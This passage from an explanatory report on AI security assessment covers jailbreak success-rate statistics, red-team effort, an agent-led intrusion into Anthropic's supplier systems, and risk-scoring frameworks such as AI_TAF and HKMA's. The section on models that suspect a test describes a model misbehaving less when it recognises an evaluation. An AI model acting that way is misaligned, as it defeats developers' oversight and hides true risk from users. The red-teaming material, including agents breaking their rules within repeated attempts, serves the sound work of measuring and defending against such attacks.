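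The problem is worse when successes are rare. If 1% of attacks on the shop's chatbot really succeed, and the judge catches 90% of them but miscounts 5% of failures, the measured rate is:

(0.90 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 5.9%

That is almost six times the true rate, and most of the reported successes are false alarms. A person can remove the false alarms with fairly little work by rereading every flagged answer. Finding the missed successes takes more work because they are among the thousands of answers that the judge did not flag. The testers can estimate their number by checking a random sample of those answers.

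Judges also do worse on some models than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Testers should therefore report a judge's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack, as well as its overall accuracy.

### Comparing success rates

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that succeed under stated conditions. Many jailbreak studies instead report the share of goals that attackers reached, and the number of attempts allowed per goal varies between studies. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they describe the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. AI researchers have compared rates based on different numbers of attempts, which is much like comparing two-year survival on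 a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a well-known alternative on the same model. But they collected 392 answers to each request for their own attack and used another model to pick the most promising one, while the alternative got only one answer per request. The extra attempts make a large difference, because an attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

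Chouldechova and colleagues also re-examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method got about 50 tries per request, but the baseline, a plain request with no jailbreak, got only one. On the small version of Llama 2, the baseline success rate was 31%. It rose to 83% when Chouldechova and colleagues gave each plain request 50 tries, with settings that made the answers more varied. The best jailbreak had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

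Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these percentages shouldn't be used to judge current models, but the arithmetic still applies. To learn whether a new filter helps, the shop's administrator needs to run the same requests on the chatbot with and without it, using the same number of attempts and the same judge. A lower rate would show only that the filter helps against the old attacks, and a determined attacker would look for new ones.

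### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the red team makes 300 independent attempts to extract customer data and all of them fail. The true success rate may be zero, but it may also be small enough for the testers to have missed it. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, we look for the rate *p* at which 300 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

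This is the same calculation that the administrator used for her sample of 300 conversations. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of attempts. An upper limit of 1% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can try more than once. At 1% per attempt, someone who makes 500 attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of about 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). More testing lowers the limit:

| Attempts in the test, all failed | Upper limit per attempt (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 500 attempts at that limit |
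|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

To keep the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success down to 5%, testers need nearly 60 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. Automated tests can make that many attempts, but two people typing into a chat window can't, so a small manual test should be judged by the weaknesses it finds and not by a clean result.

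Real attempts are neither independent nor identical, which matters more than the exact percentages. If the 300 attempts were 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and all rewordings of an idea fail for the same reason, the test was closer to ten attempts than to 300, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

The risk also depends on how much success rates vary between requests. Suppose an attacker can make 100 kinds of request to either of two chatbots, and the average success rate is 1% on both. On the first chatbot, every kind works 1% of the time, while on the second, one kind always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it 500 times has a 99% chance of breaking the first chatbot but only a 1% chance of breaking the second. An attacker who tries each kind five times still has a 99% chance against the first, and is certain to break the second.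 Chouldechova and colleagues found that success rates varied between requests in their experiments too. Settings that made answers more varied hardly changed the average success rate for a single attempt, which stayed near 20% except at the extremes. But those settings raised the success rate over 49 attempts, because they gave more requests at least a small chance of working.

Attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their later attempts. But defenders can block an account after a few suspicious messages, so the attacker may never get 500 tries.

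The calculation also covers only attacks like those in the test. If the testers wrote every message in English, the shop could infer nothing about messages in Polish from 30,000 failures. An assessor can combine the count with expectations based on the organisation's maturity, but that doesn't make up for not testing a kind of attack.

### How much effort an attack takes

The time skilled testers need to get past a model's safeguards can be more informative than a success rate, because an assessor can compare it with the time likely attackers have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports such times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Its testers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in safeguards against biological misuse. Finding one took about ten minutes of expert effort for one model and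 more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the attack still takes only one working day. Under the Common Criteria's example table, both attacks would score zero points for time, since each takes less than a day. The added effort could deter a casual user, but it would hardly slow a criminal group with several months unless the company also detects and bans attackers during their attempts.

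Public competitions bring in far more attackers, but organisers have less control over who they are. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which the public attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules, for instance by giving unauthorised access to data. Only about 3% of the attacks worked, but when the researchers built a benchmark from the results and ran it on 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The 3% is an average over good attacks, poor ones and near-copies of both, so it depends on who took part as well as on how secure the agents were.

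An attack's success also depends on how capable the attacker is compared with the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 500 pairings in which one language model attacked another. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, found little relationship between an agent's capability and its robustness. The findings may be compatible, because the competition involved a large number of human attackers, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

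Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a similar curve for AI systems attempting tasks of increasing difficulty. Irregular is an AI security company, and its method covers tests of what a system can do, not jailbreaks. A system typically succeeds almost every time on easy tasks, is unreliable on harder ones and almost always fails on the hardest. Irregular suggests reducing the curve to one number, the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a chosen threshold such as 10%. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully when an attacker can retry, because a system that succeeds on 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

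A red team less capable than the expected attacker will tend to make a system look safer than it is. Two competent testers with two weeks and a few thousand pounds resemble an operation in RAND's OC2 class. If they break in, the shop knows that OC2 attackers can too. Their failure would be some evidence that OC2 attackers would also fail, but very little evidence that a crime syndicate with ten professionals and $1 million would.

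### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026 the US security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents went through third-party software for sales, personnel, IT and administration, and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. The test was part of a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for weaknesses.

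Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contact details of customers and partners and basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the model weights. A Chinese news report on the Washington Post's coverage, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), gives more of Anthropic's account. Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

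The companies disagree about what the test means and how Cathedral behaved. Cathedral's draft report describes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Each company has something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's invitation. He concluded that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have done better, although managing outside software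 is hard for every company.

Neither side disputes that Cathedral got in, and its success is strong evidence for Sinha and colleagues' argument. Even the most thorough test of Claude could not have found a weakness in a supplier's sales software. The case also shows that a well-funded, expert developer can have a weak point that an outsider finds quickly. A high maturity score for Anthropic's own engineering would be weak evidence that its suppliers' software is secure.

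It doesn't show that Cathedral could have stolen the weights. To do that, Cathedral would have had to get from the business systems into far better protected ones, and nobody has reported that it did. But messages about advanced models could also be valuable to a rival, since RAND's experts thought that an important research idea could leak through an overheard conversation. Neither company has published these messages, so outsiders can't judge whether they were valuable.

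If Anthropic's account is right, the "12 hours" also excludes several days of failed attempts against a different part of the company, which a report on the attacker's effort should count. Even a week of work would fit within the weeks that RAND allows an OC2 operation, though Cathedral's staff and its $160 million in funding may put it in a higher class. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an unnamed Trump administration official told the Washington Post that if a group of beginners could do this, China might not be far behind. That seems right about ability, and a leading cyber power could probably have done it already. But an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to work more carefully than a researcher who plans to report the result. Anthropic's monitoring caught only some of the activity, so the case doesn't show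 how long a quieter intruder would have gone undetected.

This one case also does not show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors. Cathedral published no comparable attempt on another AI developer, and a company that invites outsiders to test it will have more known weaknesses than one that doesn't.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a supplier's sales software, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it may recognize the test. For example, an alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. The model may notice that the opportunity looks contrived.

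A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently as a result. But if it does, the measured rate of bad behaviour could be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of evaluation cases, the measured rate will be only 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10). In ordinary use, where it might have less reason for suspicion, the rate could be as high as 10%, which is 20 times the measured rate.

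Testers can compare the runs in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested with those in which it didn't. But if the model voices suspicion 95% of the time, only 50 of 1,000 runs will be free of it. The two groups may also differ in other ways, because contrived scenarios probably arouse more suspicion and may be less likely to elicit misbehavior. And a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

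The problem is most serious when testers want to know what a model would choose to do if left alone with an opportunity to cause harm. It matters less when they are trying to make a chatbot reveal an address, because a successful attempt shows that the chatbot can leak the address even if the model was suspicious, though a refusal is somewhat weaker evidence. For the shop, the best check is to replay real customers' conversations, with the personal details replaced, and mix the test messages into them.

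## How does a published framework combine maturity with attacker sophistication?

The shop's administrator now has a maturity rating, a list of threats, an investigator's view of the attackers and perhaps a red-team report. The managers want to know which problems to fix first. *AI_TAF*, the framework from which the shop example comes, gives an unusually explicit method for using this information to set priorities. It assigns each threat a risk level, then raises or lowers that level according to the team's maturity and its attackers' sophistication.

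### From a threat to a risk level

The framework has six phases, which an assessor repeats at each stage of the system's life:

1. Map the system. The assessor lists its parts, the safeguards already in place and the team responsible for each part, then rates how critical the system is and how mature the team is. Rating the attackers is optional.
2. Estimate how often each threat occurs.
3. Judge how badly each threat would affect the trustworthiness characteristics that matter for this system, and average the results.
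4. Judge how vulnerable the system is to each threat, by comparing the safeguards in place with those that catalogues such as OWASP's recommend.
5. Multiply the three ratings and apply the two adjustments.
6. Choose what to do about each risk. The options include technical safeguards and "social" ones, such as training.

The three ratings use these scales:

| Level | Threat occurs | Impact | Recommended safeguards in place |
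|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Twice a year | Severe, on all characteristics | None |
| 4 | Once a year | Substantial, on most | Up to 40% |
| 3 | Once every 2 years | Moderate, on many | 40–60% |
| 2 | Once every 5 years | Minimal, on some | 60–80% |
| 1 | Once every 10 years | Negligible | 80–99% |

The product runs from 1 to 125. Up to 24 is a low risk, 25 to 50 medium, 51 to 75 high and 76 or more very high. The assessor can tighten the scales based on how critical the system is, although criticality isn't a factor in the product. For a system of very high criticality, a threat that occurs twice in ten years counts as level 5.

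The framework assumes that the infrastructure hosting the system is secure and that somebody has ensured the integrity of the training data. An assessor who accepts the first assumption would never check suppliers' software, which Cathedral used to reach Anthropic's business systems. The second assumption fits badly with the shop example, which gives data poisoning the highest threat level.

### The two adjustments

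The first adjustment is based on the team's maturity rating. The risk falls by one level if the rating is medium or above, and rises by one level if it is below medium.

The second compares the team's rating with the attacker's. The risk falls by one level if the team's rating is higher, rises by one level if the attacker's is higher, and stays the same if they are equal.

A threat to the shop might start as a high risk. The administrator's maturity is high, so the first adjustment lowers the risk to medium, which the managers would accept. But the attackers' sophistication is very high, so the second adjustment raises the risk by one level. The managers act immediately if this adjustment applies to the original risk, because the result is very high, but they wait until next year if it applies to the lowered risk, because the result is only high.

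The paper's wording points both ways. It describes the attacker step as a further refinement, which suggests starting from the adjusted risk, but the formula uses the symbol for the original one. The results table follows the formula. Three threats in it start at low and finish at medium, and one starts at medium and finishes at "substantial", each a level above its original risk. (The threats that start at very high don't help to settle the question, because they finish there on either reading.)

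In the later paper on trustSense, Kioskli and colleagues also write that they incorporated the attacker's rating into the original risk. However, their maturity formula has the same symbol on both sides, so a programmer who followed it line by line would overwrite the original risk and get the other result.

Under the interpretation used in the results table, the maturity adjustment no longer applies once someone rates the attackers. The team's maturity then matters only in comparison with the attackers' rating.

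### What the shop would do

The example covers seven threats: data poisoning, model extraction, manipulation (inputs crafted to deceive the chatbot or bypass its restrictions), evasion (inputs that get past an AI-based filter), model inversion (recovering private training data from the chatbot's answers), overloading, and bias inherited from the training data.

In the published table, manipulation, data poisoning and model extraction have a final rating of very high, so the managers treat these three risks now and accept the other four. They would do the same under the other reading. However, the table mistakenly marks model extraction as very high, although its product of 32 is a medium risk. Its vulnerability levels for data poisoning and evasion also differ from those in the paper's own vulnerability assessment.

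With these slips corrected, and with the four risk levels that the framework defines, the choice of reading matters a great deal:

| Threat | Threat × vulnerability × impact | Original risk | Step from original risk | Step from adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Very high | Very high: treat now | Very high: treat now |
| Data poisoning | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 | High | Very high: treat now | High: next year |
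| Evasion | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 | Medium | High: next year | Medium: accept |
| Model extraction | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | Medium | High: next year | Medium: accept |
| Overloading | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 | Medium | High: next year | Medium: accept |
| Inherited bias | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 | Low | Medium: accept | Low: accept |
| Model inversion | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 | Low | Medium: accept | Low: accept |

The managers would treat four of the seven threats differently. For data poisoning, the difference is whether the chatbot is retrained for another year on conversations that may be fake.

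The number of risk bands also affects the outcome. The published table rates overloading as "substantial", a level that is in the team and threat scales but not in the risk bands. If "substantial" is a risk band between medium and high, the three medium risks rise only to substantial, and the managers accept them on either reading.

### Problems with the maturity adjustment

The maturity adjustment has no neutral level, so it always raises or lowers the estimated risk. It is also generous, because it raises the risk only for teams at the bottom level. It lowers the risk even for a medium team, which scores 2 out of 5 and which *AI_TAF* describes as having "significant gaps" in its maturity.

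Raising maturity from low to medium therefore lowers the risk by two levels. Suppose the shop's administrator was rated low and no one had rated the attackers. A threat with a high original risk would count as very high, and the managers would treat it immediately. If a training course then raised her rating to medium, the same threat would count as medium and the managers would accept it, even though the chatbot had not changed. Raising her rating from medium to very high would not change this adjustment.

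The optional attacker rating creates a further problem. For a team with at least medium maturity and a threat that starts at high, the possible results are:

| Attacker compared with team | Step from original risk | Step from adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Weaker | Medium | Low |
| Equal | High | Medium |
| Stronger | Very high | High |

On the published reading, looking into its attackers can raise such a team's risk rating or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. An organisation that wants a reassuring rating, perhaps to show to a customer, therefore has a reason to skip the step. A simple fix would be to treat an unrated attacker as equal to the team.

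Starting from the adjusted risk removes this incentive but counts maturity twice, once when it reaches medium and again when it exceeds the attacker's sophistication. A mature team facing a weak attacker could then reduce a very high risk to medium without adding any safeguards.

Maturity can also affect the ratings that are multiplied together. A mature team probably has more safeguards, which lowers the vulnerability rating. According to the paper, threats such as phishing may also vary with the team's maturity, so maturity can lower the threat rating too. Some extra credit for maturity is still reasonable, because the product of the ratings leaves out how well a team detects and recovers from attacks, where the evidence for maturity scores is strongest. But the adjustment uses the whole team score, which covers ethics, collaboration and compliance as well as resilience.

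### Is a "high" team a match for a "high" attacker?

The attacker adjustment only makes sense if the team and attacker ratings are on comparable scales. The team's rating comes from its agreement with statements about its own practices. The attacker's rating comes from scores for traits and skills, which the assessor converts into a percentage and then into a category. Neither procedure establishes that a team rated high can usually hold off an attacker rated high.

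RAND avoids this problem by defining each security level by the class of attacker it should withstand. To calibrate *AI_TAF* similarly, researchers could run exercises in which attackers with different ratings try to break into systems run by teams with different ratings. If teams rated high usually lost to attackers rated moderate, the way the framework compares the two ratings would need to change.

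Until then, small differences in scoring can change the result. A team that averages 3.8 out of 5 with equal weights, but 3.1 if resilience counts for more, could be rated either "high" or "substantial". Against a highly sophisticated attacker, a "high" rating leaves the original risk unchanged, while a "substantial" rating raises it by one level.

The adjustment also applies to threats that have no attacker. In the shop example, bias inherited from the training data rises from low to medium because criminal investigations found sophisticated attackers. But the skill of people trying to break into the chatbot doesn't make it treat customers less fairly. An assessor should apply this step only to threats that involve an adversary.

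The two adjustments don't help to rank the shop's risks either. One administrator is responsible for the whole chatbot and one attacker rating applies to it, so every threat's score moves by the same amount, except where it hits the top of the scale. Only the number of threats that cross the managers' thresholds changes. The adjustments can affect the ranking only when different teams look after different parts of a system, or when the assessor rates attackers separately for each threat.

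### What goes wrong when levels are multiplied

The product has older problems. Many organisations use *risk matrices*, tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) notes that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to use them, but little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. According to a summary by the risk consultant Talbot (2018), one of Cox's objections is that a matrix can seldom be used to determine clearly and correctly which of two randomly chosen hazards is worse.

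*AI_TAF* multiplies three ratings instead of looking up two, but it also squeezes very different risks into a few levels. The three ratings can combine in 125 ways, which give only 30 different products:

| Risk level | Combinations (of 125) |
|---|---|
| Low | 77 |
| Medium | 31 |
| High | 10 |
| Very high | 7 |

A threat needs at least a 4 on every scale to be rated very high. Suppose a threat would do the worst possible damage, the shop has no safeguard against it, and it occurs once every two years. Its product is 3 × 5 × 5 = 75, which is rated only high, so before any adjustment the managers would put off dealing with it until next year. If it occurred once every ten years, the product would be 25, and they would accept the threat.

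Opposite problems can also have the same product, as with the frequent nuisance and the rare disaster that both score 20. Risk assessments are often meant to tell such problems apart, because organisations work hardest to make the worst events rare.

A subtler difficulty is that the numbers give only the order of the levels, and the order of the products depends on the distances between them. Compare two threats against which the shop has no safeguards:

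- Threat A occurs twice a year and has an impact of 2, so its product is 5 × 5 × 2 = 50, or medium.
- Threat B occurs once every two years and has an impact of 4, so its product is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, or high.

Threat B ranks higher, but threat A occurs four times as often. Threat A does twice as much damage a year if an impact of 4 is twice as bad as an impact of 2, but threat B does more if it is ten times as bad. The scale doesn't define how much worse a 4 is than a 2, so the ranking partly reflects the choice of the numbers 1 to 5 as labels.

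The impact scale also mixes the severity of the damage with the number of characteristics affected, so a threat that ruins the chatbot's fairness but leaves everything else intact can't reach level 5. Averaging can also understate severe damage to one characteristic. If the assessor rates the impact on fairness at 5 and on robustness at 1, the average is 3, which hides the weakest characteristic. In NIST's view, that characteristic limits the system's overall trustworthiness.

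The frequency scale doesn't suit every threat either. The example rates inherited bias at level 1, "once every 10 years". But if the chatbot learned to serve some customers worse than others, it does so every day. With a threat level of 5, the product would be 100 instead of 20, and the managers would have to treat the bias now. At 20, they accept it, although fairness is one of the two characteristics they chose to assess.

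*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such scales with fully quantitative assessments, which use real units and probability distributions. The shop might estimate that poisoning would cause 200 to 2,000 wrongly promised refunds a year. At £40 each, that is £8,000 to £80,000, which the managers can compare with the cost of checking the conversations. The range is wide because little is known about how often such attacks occur, but the managers can at least see how uncertain the estimate is. Harm to fairness or privacy is much harder to express in pounds.

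Talbot defends matrices as a practical aid that brings some consistency to setting priorities, keeps a workshop on track and directs managers' attention to the biggest risks. They can mislead, though, when used by people who are inexperienced or have an agenda. For a small shop with seven threats, a rough ranking made in an afternoon may well be more useful than a statistical model that nobody finishes. The ranking becomes a problem when a level automatically determines whether anyone acts, as it does under the shop's policy.

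### Counting safeguards instead of testing them

The formula has no separate term for red-team results. *AI_TAF* mentions penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, as one way to find weaknesses. But its vulnerability scale depends only on the share of recommended safeguards in place, and the paper gives no rule for turning a test result into a vulnerability level.

Suppose the shop installs nine of ten recommended safeguards against manipulation. Its vulnerability rating falls to 1, and with threat and impact both at 5, the product is 25, a medium risk. Then a red team gets past all nine safeguards in ten minutes. An assessor who sticks to the scale would leave vulnerability at 1, but raising it to 5 would bring the product to 125. The higher rating is clearly better, and an explicit rule that a successful attack sets a minimum vulnerability level would ensure that assessors use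 it. A failed attack should lower the rating by much less than a successful one raises it, because it rules out only the attacks that the testers tried.

Counting safeguards also treats them as equally useful. Against model extraction, a limit on the number of questions probably slows a rival more than a watermark does, since a watermark mainly helps the shop prove the theft afterwards.

The vulnerability level also depends on which safeguards the assessor counts. The paper lists six against data poisoning, including the vague "use of tools", and the shop has two of them, or 33%, which gives a vulnerability level of 4. If the assessor leaves out "use of tools", the shop has two of five, or 40%, which is on the border with level 3. The product is 80 at level 4 and 60 at level 3, so this entry can decide whether the original risk is very high or high.

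Organisations that build on another company's model face a larger version of this problem. In the study of the fact-checking assistant, Tsalapati and colleagues marked 15 of the 24 safeguards as not applicable, mostly because the developers rely on outside services they can't control. If the developers put the other nine in place, they would have 100% of the applicable safeguards but 38% of the full list. The first figure implies hardly any vulnerability, and the second implies a vulnerability level of 4. The excluded safeguards still matter, because someone else's failure to clean the training data can harm the assistant's users.

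Similar doubts apply to other methods based on coverage. In *Towards Model-driven Trustworthiness Assessment of AI Systems*, Ekeh used available documentation to assess eight systems based on language models against lists of functional and security requirements. Each system met fewer than 40% of the security requirements at first, and more than 60% once the assessment included additional safeguards. Nobody attacked the systems before or after, so the results show better coverage but do not demonstrate better resistance to attack. However, Ekeh reports functional and security coverage as separate bands, so high functional coverage can't offset low security coverage, as it could in a single average.

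### How the authors respond

Seralidou and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They advise readers to use the product only for setting priorities and to check the three ratings behind it, which is a good answer to the problem that different ratings can give the same product. However, the shop's policy refers only to the final level.

They also call the one-level steps a "heuristic correction" and accept that the distances between levels may be unequal. They ask readers to interpret a step as a proportional reduction in relative risk, but the reduction isn't proportional. A step down from very high limits the score to 75 at most, which cuts a score of 125 by at least 40% but could cut a score of 76 by only about 1%.

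In the *trustSense* paper, Kioskli and colleagues suggest that organisations could later add established weighting methods, such as the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights by asking experts to compare the importance of factors two at a time. This would make the choice of the team score's weights more systematic, but it wouldn't affect the missing neutral level, the comparison between teams and attackers, or the multiplication.

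An earlier method by three of the same authors handles the adjustment more smoothly. *A Practical Human-Centric Risk Management (HRM) Methodology* (2024) multiplies the risk by the attacker's score and divides it by the user's:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Impact × Attacker ÷ User

Equal attacker and user scores leave the risk unchanged, so the formula has the neutral point that the maturity step lacks. With a very high attacker score (10) and a high user score (8), the shop's data-poisoning risk would rise by a factor of 10/8, from 60 to 75, and stay high. The method uses the weakest user's score, so one careless employee raises the risk even if the average is good. But the lowest score on the scale is 0, so the weakest attacker would reduce every risk to zero, and the weakest user would require a division by zero.

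These formulas have had little testing. In the review record of the journal version, Kioskli, Seralidou and Polemi (2025) concede that the accuracy of both profiles depends heavily on the available data, and they leave empirical verification to future research. The *AI_TAF* paper also lists live pilots and comparisons with other frameworks as future work. According to CORDIS, by the end of June 2025 the FAITH project had run workshops and dry runs with people from all seven of its pilots and used their feedback to improve the requirements and usability. The fact-checking study stopped after the fourth phase, so it did not test the product or the adjustments.

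## What other ways are there to weigh the inputs?

Under *AI_TAF*, a good maturity rating can lower a threat's risk level even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A regulator can instead set the maturity an organisation needs according to the risk. An assessor can also give each input an explicit weight, use the inputs to estimate a probability, or set them out as an argument.

### When risk sets the required maturity

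The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, launched its Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework in 2016. Lee (2016), in *The Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework*, a presentation for HKMA, described how it works:

1. The bank rates its *inherent risk*, meaning its exposure before counting any defences, as low, medium or high.
2. This rating sets the maturity the bank must reach: baseline for low risk, intermediate for medium and advanced for high.
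3. The bank rates its actual maturity and, if it falls short, plans how to close the gap.
4. If its inherent risk is medium or high, the bank also undergoes a simulated attack.

The testers use threat intelligence to write the scenarios for the simulated attack. An ordinary penetration test mostly checks technology, while the simulation also covers staff and procedures. For example, the testers might imitate a gang that tricks a payments clerk into opening an attachment, then see whether anybody notices the rest of the attack.

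The simulated attacks come last. The 30 institutions in the first round had until September 2017 to rate themselves and until June 2018 to finish the simulations, according to HKMA's *Implementation of Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework* (2018). HKMA's *Cybersecurity Fortification Initiative 2.0* (2020) introduced version 2.0, which kept the nine-month interval, so banks have some time to fix the gaps they already know about. HKMA's *Supervisory Approach on Cyber Risk Management* (2024), a statutory guideline, requires them to repeat the assessments regularly.

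If a regulator applied the same method to chatbots, one that only answers questions about opening hours might count as low risk. The shop's chatbot handles orders and customer records, so it would probably count as medium. The administrator's high maturity rating would satisfy the requirement, but it wouldn't lower the risk or excuse the shop from a red-team test.

The main weakness is that everything depends on the first rating. A bank that underestimates its inherent risk gets lighter requirements and avoids the simulated attack, the step most likely to expose the mistake.

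### What 22 banks reported

*Cybersecurity for Financial Industry* (2022), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) Business School, reports on a survey of how 22 banks fared under the first version of the framework. HKUST researchers carried out the survey between January 2019 and June 2021. The banks shared their answers to both self-assessments, which covered 51 indicators of inherent risk (such as the number of branches and whether the bank issues payment cards) and about 365 security controls.

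| Inherent risk | Banks | Average share of required controls met | Banks that met them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 88% of baseline | 1 |
| Medium | 9 | 91% of baseline, 83% of intermediate | 1 |
| High | 3 | At least 99% at every level | 2 |

Only four of the 22 banks met every control they were supposed to. Even that count overstates compliance, because a control counted as met if the bank had decided to accept the risk of doing without it. But the yes-or-no format also made some banks look worse than they were. Ten banks were marked as lacking the most commonly missing control, though eight of them had adopted part of it. The banks scored lowest on managing suppliers, and Cathedral used that kind of weakness to get into Anthropic's business systems.

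By default, a bank's overall inherent risk rating was the level it had chosen most often across the indicators. A bank with 20 low, 16 medium and 15 high answers would therefore have counted as low risk, even though 31 of its 51 answers were medium or high. Version 2.0 moves a bank up to medium if its low answers don't outnumber its medium and high answers combined. When the researchers applied the new rule to their sample, two of the ten low-risk banks moved up, the two with the highest risk scores. The new rule still doesn't account for how severe the minority of answers are, so a bank with 26 low answers and 25 high ones would remain low risk unless it overrode the default.

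Information about attackers hardly affected the ratings. Seven of the 51 indicators concerned past attacks, and low-, medium- and high-risk banks averaged 10, 12 and 11 out of 21 on these. The groups differed mostly in their technology and the services they offered, such as mobile banking. Information about attackers matters more in the simulation, where threat intelligence shapes the scenarios.

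The researchers checked the self-ratings against the banks' use of website certificates, which prove a site's identity and let it encrypt traffic. Banks with higher maturity scores had used certificates in more of the 17 half-year periods from 2012 to mid-2020, and maturity explained about 40% of the variation. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect real habits. But ten of the 17 periods came before the framework took effect, so the framework can't have caused much of the pattern. Maturity didn't significantly predict whether a bank used weak types of certificate, so the ratings were apparently a better guide to whether a bank had a safeguard than to how well it had implemented it.

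The study doesn't cover the simulated attacks, so it can't show whether highly rated banks withstood them better. It also doesn't compare the number of incidents before and after the assessments, which HKUST Business School recommends as a next step. Only one of the 22 banks reported any breaches, so such a comparison would need a much larger sample or a longer period.

HKMA is now paying more attention to what happens after a breach. Its *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) warns banks that advanced AI could make attacks faster and more frequent, and that breaches will become more likely. It announces a further framework for testing how well banks respond and recover, with a first run at selected institutions planned for late 2026.

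### Weights and minimum scores

HKMA's method helps decide what one organisation must do, but it doesn't rank several systems that all meet the standard. Multi-criteria methods rank them by giving each criterion an explicit weight. In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare the criteria two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

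Suppose the shop's managers want to replace their chatbot. They judge the candidates on red-team results, the supplier's maturity, and how well the protections match the likely attackers. They decide that test results matter three times as much as maturity and five times as much as the match with attackers, and that maturity matters twice as much as the match. One common way to turn these comparisons into weights is to take the geometric mean for each criterion:

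- Test results: (1 × 3 × 5)^(1/3) ≈ 2.47
- Maturity: (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.87
- Match with attackers: (1/5 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.46

Dividing each number by their total, 3.80, gives weights of 65%, 23% and 12%. The comparisons can also show where the managers' judgments contradict each other. The managers said that test results matter three times as much as maturity, and maturity twice as much as the match. This implies that test results matter six times as much as the match, but the managers said five. A discrepancy this small is harmless, while a large one would be a reason to discuss the comparisons again.

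The managers then score two chatbots from 1 to 5:

| | Test results (65%) | Maturity (23%) | Match with attackers (12%) | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Chatbot B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3 |

Chatbot A wins comfortably, even though it scored 1 for its match with attackers because any of the supplier's temporary staff can edit its training data. The red team could not have found this because it attacked through the chat window. The managers would have to raise the weight of the third criterion from 12% to more than a third before chatbot B won. A minimum rule, such as "at least 3 on every criterion", would reject chatbot A whatever the weights.

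The Hong Kong data show how much the choice of rule can matter. Twelve of the 22 banks met at least 90% of their required controls, but only four met all of them. A bank's percentage doesn't show whether the missing controls are trivial or would let an attacker in.

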